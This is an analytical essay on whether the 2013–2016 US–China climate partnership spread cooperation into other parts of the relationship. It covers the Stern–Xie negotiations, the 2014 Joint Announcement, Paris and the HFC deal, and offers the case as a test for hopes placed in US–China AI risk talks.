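# The US–China climate partnership of 2014–2016 as a test of whether cooperation spreads

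## What spillover would mean, and how to tell whether it happened

The US–China climate partnership was the set of climate agreements, working groups and envoy contacts that the governments of Barack Obama and Xi Jinping built between 2013 and 2016. Its best-known product was the Joint Announcement of 12 November 2014, in which the two presidents set out their countries' post-2020 climate targets. The partnership also helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. Many of its advocates wanted lower emissions, but they also expected that two governments which distrusted each other would learn to work together on climate change, and that this would improve the rest of the relationship. People now have the same hope for official US–China talks on the risks of artificial intelligence, and the record of the climate partnership is one way to check it.

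At first sight, the record is mixed. On 31 March 2016, Obama and Xi (2016) declared in *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* that climate change had become "a pillar" of the relationship over the previous three years. When they met in Washington that day, Xi restated China's claim to the islands and reefs of the South China Sea and asked the United States not to take sides in the territorial disputes there, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2016).

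Forty days later the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence sailed within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, which China occupies and where it has built a runway. A state's territorial waters usually extend 12 nautical miles, and the US Navy conducts these "freedom of navigation operations" to contest claims that Washington considers excessive. China scrambled fighter jets (Martina, Torode and Blanchard 2016, *China Scrambles Fighter Jets as U.S. Navy Tests Freedom of Navigation*). Mirasola (2016, *Scholars and Officials Debate*) counted two jets, and three Chinese warships following the destroyer. The Diplomat's *South China Sea* (2016) counted this as the third such operation since China began building artificial islands in the area. The first took place in October 2015, a month after Obama and Xi called climate "a new pillar" in their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate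 Change* (2015). In September 2016, the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* called it "a central pillar".

These facts fit two readings. Climate cooperation may have helped sustain the relationship, and the encounters at sea would have gone worse without it. Or climate policy and naval policy may have proceeded independently, and the presidents used the word "pillar" for a part of the relationship that happened to be going well.

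### Four ways to connect two issues

Telling these readings apart takes a few terms.

- *Spillover* is cooperation on one issue causing cooperation on another that would otherwise not have happened, or not so soon. If climate negotiators came to trust each other, and the two governments reached a trade deal only because of that trust, that would be spillover.
- *Insulation* is cooperation on one issue continuing while relations on others worsen, with little effect in either direction. The climate work of 2016 looks like this, since it went on after the encounter at Fiery Cross Reef.
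- *Reverse linkage* is a dispute on another issue damaging or suspending cooperation, as when China halted climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan, the self-governing island that it claims as its territory.
- *Common cause* is a third factor, such as a coming summit, producing agreements on several issues at once without one causing another. Xi's trip to Washington in March 2016, for a summit on nuclear security, yielded a joint statement on climate and another on nuclear security within hours.

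Spillover means cooperation that "would otherwise not have happened", which nobody can observe directly, so the order of events alone can never establish it. Common cause is probably the hardest alternative to rule out. A summit could produce both a climate deal and other agreements, because presidents want things to announce when they meet and officials in many departments work to the same deadline. A climate deal might also make a summit worth holding, and the summit might then produce the other agreements, which would still be spillover, though indirect.

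An *anchor* is an area of cooperation that people expect to steady the whole relationship in bad times, whether or not it does. Commerce had that role before climate did. In a Washington speech, *Toward a New Model of Major-Country Relations* (Wang 2013), China's foreign minister Wang Yi called economic cooperation a "stabilizer" that had kept relations moving through rough periods. Two years later, in *New Realities in the U.S.-China Relationship*, Haenle and Sherman (2015) still described American business as a historical anchor, but warned that Chinese protectionism and accusations of hacking were wearing away its support. The official word "pillar" is vaguer, because it can mean either something that bears weight or just a large part of the whole.

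### The expectation, stated in advance

The hope that climate cooperation would improve the wider relationship is almost six years older than the Joint Announcement. In January 2009, days before Obama took office, Lieberthal and Sandalow (2009) expressed it in *Overcoming Obstacles to U.S.-China Cooperation on Climate Change*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They argued that the two countries' distrust of each other's long-term intentions had grown and could eventually become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, cooperation on climate could help move relations "to a new stage", while a failure to cooperate could bring significant new tensions.

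In their memo to the two presidents, Lieberthal and Sandalow also put mutual distrust first among four obstacles to climate cooperation. The other three were differing expectations about technology, differing expectations about finance, and a belief on both sides that the costs would be high. In their argument, distrust was therefore both a problem that climate cooperation would help to reduce and an obstacle to that cooperation. To get around this, they suggested working on clean energy first, because it raised fewer ideological differences than climate change itself, and choosing a few visible projects that did not need large new budgets.

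Lieberthal was blunter about the difficulty that June, when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Challenges and Opportunities for U.S.-China Cooperation on Climate Change* that cooperation had to rest on trust, and that the trust was "not yet there". If trust has to come first, then a climate agreement is partly a sign that relations have already improved, and other agreements from the same period may be too. The agreements would then have a common cause, though from outside this would look a lot like spillover.

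*Common Challenge, Collaborative Response* (2009), published by the Asia Society and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change in the same month as the Brookings study, expressed a bolder version of the hope. It argued explicitly that joint work on climate would build mutual trust and add a new common interest at a time when Americans were growing sceptical of economic integration with China. That trust would then make the two countries better able to cooperate on other strategic challenges. If they failed, recriminations over energy and climate would deepen each side's suspicion of the other's intentions and make it harder to work together on a wide range of issues.

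The two documents of January 2009 are better read as the view of one circle of American specialists than as independent evidence of what experts thought. The Asia Society and Pew Center on Global Climate Change listed Lieberthal and Sandalow among the roadmap project's collaborators and cited their study. Several people in this circle soon had government jobs. Steven Chu co-chaired the project until Obama chose him as energy secretary, and Todd Stern, a contributor, became the US special envoy for climate change. A third document, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Broadening the Bilateral* (2009), made the same argument when the committee's chairman was John Kerry, who was secretary of state by 2013.

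In April of that year, during a visit by Kerry to Beijing, the two governments adopted the idea. Their statement, printed in full in China Daily's *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013), set up a Climate Change Working Group. It also affirmed that climate work could serve as a pillar of the relationship, build mutual trust and "pave the way for a stronger overall collaboration". Because the governments said this 19 months before the Joint Announcement, it counts as a prediction that can be tested against later events, rather than an explanation participants gave afterwards.

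It is less clear how firmly the Chinese side held the view that cooperation would spread. Such sentences in a joint statement commit governments to little. When Wang spoke that September, climate was one item in a long list, and he proposed the Asia-Pacific as the "testing ground" for cooperation. If the two countries could avoid confrontation there, he reasoned, nothing need stop them from coexisting in other parts of the world. The American specialists wanted to start with a relatively easy subject and work outward, while Wang wanted to start in the region with the most dangerous disputes. He also asked the United States to respect China's interests there, including on Taiwan.

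### A strong claim and a weak claim

The 2009 writers ran together two predictions that need separate tests.

The strong claim is that trust from climate work produces agreements elsewhere. If so, agreements in other fields should follow the climate deals, with some evidence of how climate cooperation led to them. The claim would be weaker if those agreements were well under way before the climate deals, if their negotiators had no dealings with the climate envoys, or if pressure or self-interest in the other field was enough to explain them. It would also be weaker if agreements appeared only where the two governments already wanted much the same thing, because trust ought to make the most difference where its absence is the main obstacle.

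The weak claim, or anchor idea, is that climate contact keeps relations from getting worse, or slows their decline. It is much harder to refute, because a defender can answer any bad news by saying that things would otherwise have been worse. Worsening relations in 2015 and 2016 therefore don't disprove it. But the claim can still be tested. If climate contact steadies a relationship, there should be moments when a government held back from some step to protect the climate work, or used the climate channel to calm a dispute or restart frozen talks. A thorough search that found no such moments would count against the weak claim. So would a crisis in which climate contact was among the first things a government cut off, since the contact was supposed to steady relations at such times.

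Under either claim, cooperation could also spread through the public instead of through officials. Haenle and Sherman, writing ten months after the Joint Announcement, thought that visible cooperation would change how Americans and Chinese saw the relationship and so give leaders "space" to handle harder issues. If they were right, cooperation could spread without the climate envoys and the military negotiators ever meeting, but there should be some sign that leaders felt they had more room at home.

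The 2009 warnings about failure also imply a more modest benefit. If a quarrel over emissions would have soured relations, a climate agreement helps just by removing the quarrel. That could well be true, but it gives no reason to expect progress on other issues.

### Four questions for each case

The later cases range from refrigerants to military safety rules, and the same four questions apply to each.

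1. Did the other agreement follow the climate deal? If officials had largely settled it before November 2014, the Joint Announcement cannot have caused it. The date when serious negotiation began usually matters more than the date of signature, though a stalled negotiation that suddenly speeds up after a climate deal would fit the "not so soon" part of the definition.
2. Did the same people or channels carry it? Stern led the working group with Xie Zhenhua of China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and they reported to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a high-level forum on the whole relationship. Because that forum dealt with so much, finding two subjects on its agenda shows little. The same goes for the two presidents, who put their names to almost everything. A climate envoy who carried a message on another subject would be much better evidence.
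3. Is there a sufficient explanation without climate? A threat of sanctions, a disease outbreak or a shared commercial interest may be enough. Climate might still have helped at the margin in such a case, but there would be no particular reason to believe it.
4. Did it last? An agreement that rests on trust should survive a change of president or a crisis better than one that the two sides put together for a summit.

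The third question is the most informative. The fourth is the least reliable, because an agreement can collapse for reasons unrelated to how it came about, and self-interest can keep one alive without trust. Counting yes answers will not settle much, since there are only a handful of cases and most involve the same two presidents. Testimony from participants can help, but those who built the climate partnership have a reason to credit it with wide effects. Testimony that climate had mattered would be more convincing from a cyber or military negotiator than from a climate envoy.

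### Relations in 2013

Judging whether relations later improved, or stopped getting worse, requires a baseline. In 2013 the two economies were closely linked. Trade between them had grown from $5 billion in 1981 to $536 billion in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2013). Political and military trust had not grown as much.

The Obama administration was shifting military, diplomatic and economic effort towards Asia, a policy it called a rebalance. Donilon (2013), Obama's national security adviser, gave the official account that March in *The United States and the Asia-Pacific in 2013*. The US would base 60 percent of its fleet in the Pacific by 2020 and strengthen its alliances with Japan, South Korea and Australia. It was also negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among eleven countries that did not include China. Donilon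 rejected the idea that any of this was meant to contain China, though IDSA's *America’s Asia Strategy in Obama’s Second Term* noted that the Chinese feared it was. He mentioned climate change in only part of one sentence, but he also called the thin contact between the two militaries a "critical deficiency" and complained that hackers in China were stealing business secrets "on an unprecedented scale".

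Xi, who became president that month, had his own formula, a "new type of great-power relations" (often "major-country" in official translations). He first proposed it on a visit to Washington in February 2012 (Carnegie Endowment, 2014) and put it to Obama again in June 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Wang summed it up as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation.

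The problem was "mutual respect", which covered what Beijing calls its core interests, including sovereignty and territorial integrity. Campbell and Murray (2013), in *China Seeks a “New Type of Major-Country Relationship” with the United States*, an analysis by the staff of a congressional commission, thought China might use the formula to press for fewer American arms sales to Taiwan and an end to US military surveillance off its coast. Paul Haenle, a former White House China director, described similar worries among American officials in the Carnegie Endowment's *A New Type of Great Power Relations* (2013). He also noted that Obama had accepted the general idea in slightly different words. According to the White House transcript, Obama spoke at Sunnylands of a "new model of cooperation".

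The meeting went fairly well. Obama and Xi agreed on climate change and North Korea's nuclear programme but differed over cyber espionage, arms sales to Taiwan and the maritime disputes, according to The Asan Forum's *A New Type of Relationship between Major Countries and South Korea*. This was 17 months before the Joint Announcement, so a later agreement on cyber espionage or the maritime disputes would be better evidence of spillover than one on North Korea, where the two presidents already agreed.

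## How the climate partnership was made, 2013–2016

Stern and Xie, who later led the working group together, first met in March 2009, when Xie came to Washington. In an oral-history interview, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), Stern recalled telling Xie that the two countries quarrelled over the South China Sea, the Dalai Lama, currency and intellectual property, and had long been antagonists on climate too. But they would have to work together on climate, he argued, and it could become a "positive pillar" of the relationship. Stern was bringing Xie, who ran China's climate policy, an idea from Washington's think tanks. He had contributed to the Asia Society and Pew roadmap published two months before the meeting. He found Xie "pretty open" to the idea, though he didn't know whether Xie liked it straight away.

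That December they were on opposite sides at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen.

### From Copenhagen to the working group

The quarrel at Copenhagen was over a division made in 1992, when the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the later climate agreements, sorted countries into developed and developing. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for the developed countries only. American officials called this division the "firewall", and it was a large part of the reason the protocol had no chance in the Senate. By 2009 China was the world's largest emitter but was still classed as developing. Stern wanted an agreement without the firewall, which Xie's government wanted to keep.

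By Stern's account, Obama wanted to see China's premier, Wen Jiabao, on the last day. Obama's staff had trouble finding Wen, then heard he was in a conference room in another part of the building. Obama walked in unannounced with Stern, Hillary Clinton, who was then secretary of state, and several others, and found Wen meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. They bargained for 45 minutes to an hour. China gave way on two points. It accepted a form of international review of developing countries' own emission reports, and it agreed that countries would submit their pledges to the UN instead of just announcing them at home. That broke the deadlock over the Copenhagen Accord, but too many countries objected for the conference to adopt the accord, so the delegates only "took note" of it.

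The ill feeling was public. Legal Planet's *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015) quotes one of China's lead negotiators suggesting that Stern was "ignorant" or "extremely irresponsible". It also quotes a widely read article of the time that claimed China had "wrecked" the deal. Stern writes in his memoir, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2024), that the American side never saw the conference as a failure. He thought the accord began "an essential pivot away from the old firewall paradigm", a line quoted in RealClearWire's *Stern’s Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), a review by a sceptic of the Paris Agreement.

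Stern had a point. Pizer's *Early Engagement with China* describes how the negotiations moved after Copenhagen towards an arrangement in which countries made pledges. At Durban in 2011, governments decided that the next agreement would be "applicable to all Parties". The United States and China could hardly have bargained over each other's emissions, but they could now present their own targets together.

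Contact became much closer in 2013. Soon after becoming secretary of state, Kerry ordered that every meeting between senior American diplomats and top foreign officials include climate change, according to The New York Times' *Kerry Quietly Makes Priority of Climate Pact*. The Climate Change Working Group, which he and Chinese officials set up in Beijing that April, started joint projects on vehicles, smart grids, carbon capture, energy efficiency, emissions data, forests and industrial boilers. Most of this work was technical, but according to China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021), a Chinese account of these years, such projects built trust among environment, energy and transport officials, which made it easier for the leaders to agree. The projects also suited the Americans because they could go ahead despite the deadlock in Congress.

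Stern and Xie met often that year. Each took the other to his home town. Stern took Xie to a Cubs baseball game in Chicago and also had him to dinner at his house in Washington. They also negotiated a short agreement on refrigerants for the two presidents to announce at Sunnylands.

### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014 Kerry called Stern to his office and asked what they were going to do next. One idea Stern's team considered was for the two countries to announce their post-2020 targets together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Governments were due to settle a new global agreement in Paris a year later, and early targets from the two largest emitters would put pressure on everyone else. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States, because China usually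 negotiated as one of the developing countries.

Goodell's *How a deal was sealed*, written within weeks of the announcement, reconstructs what happened next. Goodell had travelled with the American delegation that summer, and he interviewed Stern and John Podesta. Podesta, the White House counsellor who ran Obama's climate policy, had been Stern's boss in the Clinton White House. Goodell quotes no Chinese negotiator, so his account of Beijing's reasons is mostly second-hand.

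Stern first raised the plan for joint targets in February, when he phoned Xie from Seoul a few days before joining Kerry in Beijing. Xie was interested, and Kerry then raised it with Xi and other Chinese leaders. On 15 February the two governments issued a joint statement on climate change and air pollution (IISD 2014), but they did not disclose the plan. According to Podesta, the Chinese leaders found it interesting but "were not eager to pursue it".

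In March Obama sent Xi a private letter urging a climate agreement. It also dealt with North Korea's nuclear programme and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Here, at least, climate and hard security questions shared a channel, but the presidents used it for nearly everything, and nothing in Goodell's account suggests that Obama offered a concession on one subject to get something on another.

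The American position became stronger in June, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan, rules to cut power-plant emissions by 30 percent by 2030. Stern and Podesta could now show how the United States might meet a target without Congress. In July, the day before the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue opened in Beijing, they and the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, spent a full day with their Chinese counterparts trying to work out what different cuts would cost. They also met Zhang Gaoli, the vice-premier responsible for climate. The Chinese told them that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. On the last day of the Dialogue, Stern still didn't know whether China would offer a cap on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

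Obama wrote to Xi again in the first week of September. His two-page letter discussed the coming visit and stressed the climate announcement. Xi did not attend a UN climate summit in New York later that month, which some outsiders took as a bad sign. But Zhang, who went in his place, asked to see Obama and told him that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it in Beijing around the time of the APEC summit.

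Between July and September, China moved the date forward from some time in 2015 to November 2014. Obama's second letter may have helped. But Xi was also about to host a major summit, and according to Goodell, the Chinese clearly wanted something big to announce in the last week before it. The timing of the climate deal therefore owed much to the summit, which was also a deadline for officials working on visas, tariffs and military safety. This is what we would expect if the summit were a common cause of progress in all these areas.

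China did not propose figures until the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern visited Xie's commission. The Chinese offered to have their carbon dioxide emissions peak by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Chinese said the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had approved 2030. The Chinese had also mentioned an internal goal of getting 20 percent of their energy from non-fossil sources, and the Americans pressed them to make it public. The Chinese hesitated and asked for wording on the separate obligations of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept. Podesta and Stern left Beijing without a deal, and the two sides still had none when Obama left for China.

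The two sides settled the last points the day before the summit began. China agreed to publish the 20 percent goal and to try to peak its emissions early. On the firewall, they agreed to keep the 1992 convention's language of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which protected China's position as a developing country. They also added a clause about differing national circumstances, which allowed the Americans to argue that a country's duties should change as its circumstances did. Governments later put the same formula in the Paris Agreement.

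Nobody had leaked the plan in nine months, and Stern remembered the press as "completely shocked" on 12 November.

### What each government promised

The Joint Announcement's operative terms take up three sentences in the text printed in the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014).

- The United States "intends" to reduce its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level in 2025, and to make "best efforts" to reach 28 percent.
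- China "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to make "best efforts" to peak early. It also intends to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy consumption to around 20 percent by 2030.
- Both intend to keep working to increase their ambition over time.

The American target covers all greenhouse gases and has a base year, while the Chinese peak covers only carbon dioxide, and China did not say how high it would be. Even specialists got this slightly wrong: the day after the announcement, Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison (2014) wrote in *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* that both targets were relative to 2005. In a 2019 interview, Stern recalled that China's main measure had been the energy intensity of its economy. The 2014 text has no such target, so his interview is probably more reliable on people and motives than on the terms.

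Both targets were substantial on paper. The United States would have to roughly double the pace of its emission cuts, from 1.2 percent a year to between 2.3 and 2.8 percent, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement. To reach 20 percent, China would have to build another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, more than the capacity of all the coal-fired power plants it had in 2014.

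Neither promise depended on the other, which is the most important point for the question of trust. The presidents announced their "respective" actions, each set by its own government, with no inspections or penalties. This was deliberate. In the U.S. State Department's *Climate Change Communications Package* (2015), a cable to American embassies, Stern's office said that a system which started from a global temperature goal and shared out emission limits would drive countries away. It preferred that each country choose its own target and publish it early enough for others to criticise. It also wanted at least one part of every target to be unconditional, so that it did not depend on what anyone else did. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) credits this "pledge and review" design to a team of mostly career civil servants under Stern, though a British negotiator, Pete Betts, had suggested something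 similar.

The two governments could make this deal without much trust in each other. If China had missed its target, American cuts would have done less good for the climate, but the United States would have been no less safe and would still have had the cleaner power plants. In an arms-control treaty, by contrast, a country that dismantles its missiles may be in danger if the other side cheats.

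Each government had to be comfortable with the other's target before the presidents appeared together, because a weak target from either country would have embarrassed the other's president. Stern wrote in his memoir that the two presidents had "tied the two sides' fortunes together" and made success in Paris an imperative. Pizer goes further and describes a wish to "mutually enforce each other's efforts", but embarrassment was the only means of enforcement either government had.

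American critics thought the deal was lopsided. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it a swindle because the United States had promised deep cuts within a decade, while China could let its emissions grow until 2030. Podesta and Stern had expected this criticism, so they pushed hard for the 20 percent goal. Ten years later, a RealClearWire review of Stern's memoir argued that China had never wanted to decarbonise and that each country does as it chooses under the Paris Agreement. If the critics were right that China promised little beyond its existing plans, the deal may have been bad climate policy and is also weaker evidence of trust, because it required even less of either side.

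### Why each side wanted it

China's leaders had strong domestic reasons to limit emissions. One study that Goodell cites found that air pollution contributed to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010, and the US ambassador, Max Baucus, told him that the government would have "a social revolt" on its hands if it did not deal with the problem. Most of the pollution came from coal, so cleaning the air would also cut carbon. The economy was also slowing, and the coal and steel industries had excess capacity. The government had stopped judging local officials mainly by growth and was forcing local authorities to burn less coal, as China-US Focus describes. These changes made it easier to promise that emissions would peak. The White House gave much the same reasons for expecting China's emissions to peak before 2030.

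China also wanted to repair its image after Copenhagen, and its leaders wanted the world to see it as a "responsible major developing country" (Legal Planet's translation of the official phrase).

A bill to limit carbon dioxide had failed in the Senate in 2010, so after his re-election Obama turned to regulation, mainly through the EPA. Officials based the 26–28 percent target on what they thought they could achieve under existing law. Relying on existing law made a deal possible without Congress, but also left it fragile. The political scientist David Victor told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". The announcement also helped Obama answer domestic opponents of climate regulation, who had long said that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing.

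Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change* attributes the cooperation partly to changes in each country's domestic politics and partly to both governments' dislike of treaties that bound them to internationally negotiated limits. Both governments also wanted the Paris climate talks to succeed.

According to China-US Focus, leaders in both capitals also wanted some area of practical cooperation that could help stabilise relations and keep up "a modicum of trust" as tensions grew after 2013 over the East and South China Seas, cybersecurity and trade rules. This is one of the clearer Chinese statements of the anchor idea, although it dates from 2021 and mentions no dispute that climate contact calmed. In this account, bad relations were a reason for climate cooperation, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect.

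### Paris and Hangzhou

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Obama turned from their own countries' targets to the rules of the coming agreement. They said it should reflect the difference between developed and developing countries "in relevant elements" and "in an appropriate manner", so negotiators could handle the difference issue by issue instead of dividing the whole agreement into two sets of rules. They also backed stronger reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Obama and Wen had fought over review at Copenhagen six years earlier.

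Each president also announced commitments for his own country. Xi promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 60 to 65 percent from the 2005 level by 2030, which may be the target that Stern later dated to 2014. He also planned to start a national emissions trading system in 2017 and offered 20 billion yuan to help other developing countries deal with climate change. Obama pointed to the final Clean Power Plan, whose target was now a 32 percent cut in power-sector emissions, and reaffirmed a $3 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which supports developing countries.

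By the time the Paris conference opened on 30 November, about 186 countries had submitted climate plans. Xie thought the Joint Announcement had driven this, and it probably helped, though the UN had already invited countries to submit plans before the conference. Obama and Xi met on the opening day and again promised to work together for an ambitious result.

The two delegations still bargained hard, and Stern remembered "wrestling" with the Chinese until about two days before the end. He later wrote in a letter to Xie that, on the night of Wednesday 9 December, Xie had told him it was time for the two of them to assert their leadership and resolve the remaining tough issues. Stern thought the talks that followed helped secure the agreement, which the conference adopted that Saturday. Xie also credited France, the host, and Stern insisted in his memoir that many other countries had played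 crucial roles.

In their statement of 31 March 2016, Obama and Xi promised that both countries would sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April and take the steps needed to join it that year. They called their work on climate "an enduring legacy". On 3 September, in Hangzhou, China, where Xi was about to host the G20 summit, they gave the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, their documents for joining the agreement. Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate, although people often call this step the joint ratification. The agreement came into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump, who had promised to leave it, won the presidential election.

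### The other results of the two summits

Climate was one item among many at the two summits where the presidents made their biggest climate announcements. Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison note that in 2014 the United States was accusing China of "coercive" tactics against Japan and the Philippines in maritime disputes. Glaser found in *Summit Provides Renewed Momentum for Better Ties* that tensions over the South China Sea persisted alongside the new agreements.

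The table's entries for the Beijing summit come from the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) on Obama's visit and a summary by Lawrence and colleagues. Its entries for the Washington summit come from the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015) and the *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

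| Field | Beijing, November 2014 | Washington, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Two non-binding memoranda, on notice of major military activities and on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air (with detailed rules only for ships) | New annexes on air-to-air encounters and crisis communications; Chinese navy to join the RIMPAC 2016 exercise |
| Coast guards | None listed | Commitment in principle to negotiate rules of behaviour |
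| Cyber | None listed | Agreement against state-backed theft of commercial secrets |
| Trade and investment | Understanding on more than 200 tariff lines for a wider Information Technology Agreement; pursuit of a bilateral investment treaty | Promise to "intensify" the investment treaty talks; pledges on technology standards and against forced technology transfer |
| Finance | None listed | Pledges on the World Bank, regional development banks and the International Monetary Fund |
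| Travel | Business and tourist visas valid for ten years, student visas for five | A joint tourism year for 2016 |
| Health and development | Joint work on Ebola in Liberia; long-term work on infectious diseases | First memorandum on global development work |
| Nuclear proliferation | More work in a group that first met on 3 November 2014 | Cooperation on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea |
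| Terrorism | Action on foreign fighters and terrorist funding | Further action on foreign fighters; planned exchange of financial intelligence |
| Afghanistan | A three-way dialogue with the Afghan government | Support for reconciliation and economic development |
| Law enforcement | Work on fugitives, counterfeit goods and corruption | Progress on returning Chinese fugitives and illegal immigrants |
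| Nature | Action against illegal wildlife trade | More on wildlife trafficking; ocean conservation |

### Who came to trust whom

The best evidence of trust is a pair of private letters. Stern wrote to Xie five days after the Paris conference, and Xie answered on New Year's Eve. Climate Home News (2016) printed the exchange in October 2016, after WikiLeaks released thousands of emails from Podesta's account. Stern thanked Xie for his friendship and wrote that they had respected each other "even when we argue". Xie mentioned the grandchild he was expecting and described the two of them as partners as well as "opponents" safeguarding national interests. Given the visits home and seven years of negotiating, there is little reason to doubt the friendship, although diplomats' letters of thanks are usually warm and Stern forwarded this one to colleagues.

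This trust had a practical use. Stern said that he and Xie had to "drill and drill" until each understood the other's real limits. When the Chinese told the Americans in October 2014 that 2030 was as early as they could go, the Americans worked within that date rather than treating it as a bluff, and looked for improvements in the 20 percent goal and the promise to try to peak early. Each team also had to rely on the other to keep the talks secret for months, although both had good reason to keep quiet about a deal that might still fail.

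There is much less evidence that the presidents trusted each other. Orville Schell, a long-time China specialist at the Asia Society, told Goodell that there was "no warmth between them" but that both knew they had to work together. Li Shuo, who worked for Greenpeace in Beijing, thought it "very hard for either side to believe what the other is saying". Lieberthal had told the Senate in 2009 that cooperation would have to rest on trust, but five years later the two countries were able to reach a deal because their envoys were friends and each president had his own reasons for wanting it.

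Trust between the envoys could have spread to other fields through Kerry, Zhang and the two presidents, who dealt with far more than climate. But neither Stern's interview nor Goodell's reconstruction describes Stern or Xie carrying a message on another subject. The working group's projects brought together environment, energy and transport officials, who were not negotiating over warships or hacking.

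Xie wanted the partnership to have wider effects. In his letter he called it a "successful model" that the two countries should carry forward into other areas of their relationship. He still expressed this as a hope, even though he was writing after both summits, when the agreements in the table already existed. Stern claimed only that they had "lifted climate change to a central place in our bilateral relationship". Two letters of thanks are not a full assessment, but neither man mentioned a case of spillover, though they had the most reason to notice one and be proud of it.

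Xie called the model "our new pattern of major country relationship", a version of Xi's formula from 2012. Xi had told Obama in Paris that climate could illustrate it, and Stern, who understood the formula as a wish for harmony, wrote to Xie that they had "in fact, made it so". By then the US government had stopped using the phrase for fear of seeming to accept China's core interests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Success on climate thus gave Beijing a favorable example of a slogan that Washington had dropped over the same disputes that cooperation was supposed to ease.

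Haenle and Sherman hoped that cooperation would spread through trust between the two publics, but that trust had an uneven start. The announcement was a lead story in every major American outlet surveyed for Inside Energy & Environment's *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014), but Chinese media gave it a very different emphasis.

Podesta had planned to leave the White House in early 2015. Stern and Xie had both retired from climate diplomacy by October 2016, when their letters became public.

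## Refrigerants, aircraft emissions and clean-energy trade

If cooperation on climate change spreads at all, it should spread first to closely related subjects. US and Chinese officials already understood why these subjects mattered and could often talk to the people they had dealt with on emission targets.

### Refrigerants

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the gases in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them because they do not damage the ozone layer, unlike the chemicals that governments were phasing out under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. But many HFCs warm the climate far more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. In *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), the White House warned that, without controls, HFC emissions could grow to nearly 20 percent of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

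Governments disagreed over which treaty should cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). As greenhouse gases, HFCs fell under the UN climate convention, which had a firewall between the obligations of developed and developing countries. The Montreal Protocol had no such firewall. Stern pointed out in his Georgetown University interview that it gave developing countries much the same duties as developed ones, starting about ten years later. It also had a fund to help them pay. The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing since about 2009 to add HFCs to the protocol, even though HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer.

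At Sunnylands in June 2013, Xi agreed to use the protocol's "expertise and institutions" to phase down the production and consumption of HFCs. The two presidents also agreed that countries would keep reporting HFC emissions under the climate convention, which probably made it easier for China to agree. Hart (2013), in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, treated the understanding as a change in Beijing's position. Stern and Xie had started negotiating it in Beijing and finished by phone over a couple of weeks. Stern remembered it as the summit's biggest single result. In September, the presidents went further and backed a formal group under the protocol to discuss costs, financial support, safety and an amendment, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*.

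Sunnylands came before the Joint Announcement, so any influence ran from the smaller deal to the larger. There is some evidence of such influence. In June 2013 Achim Steiner, the head of the UN Environment Programme, called the HFC deal a "confidence builder" that might help bring about a universal climate agreement. In Stern's account, Kerry's request for a next step, which led to the joint targets, came after this good year with China. The envoys had reached one small agreement, and the presidents had seen that announcing a climate deal together harmed neither of them.

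This looks like spillover only if refrigerants and emission targets count as separate issues. The same two envoys handled both, and the two governments treated both as climate issues. The joint targets might also have come about without Sunnylands, since the Beijing summit and the Paris conference would have taken place anyway.

Durwood Zaelke, whose organisation IGSD campaigns for cuts in fast-acting climate pollutants, said at the time that the Sunnylands deal made a phase-down of HFCs "all but inevitable". He also thought it prepared the two countries to deal with other such pollutants, including methane and black carbon. He was right about HFCs, though it took three more years. His prediction about the other pollutants was less accurate. The White House list of climate outcomes from Hangzhou in September 2016 mentions methane only as something the United States was regulating at home.

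In Hangzhou, the presidents promised to work for an HFC amendment that year, with early dates for the first limits and more money for developing countries. Six weeks later, on the morning of 15 October 2016, delegates in Kigali, Rwanda, adopted the amendment after negotiating all night. The whole negotiation took seven years, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note for the tenth anniversary.

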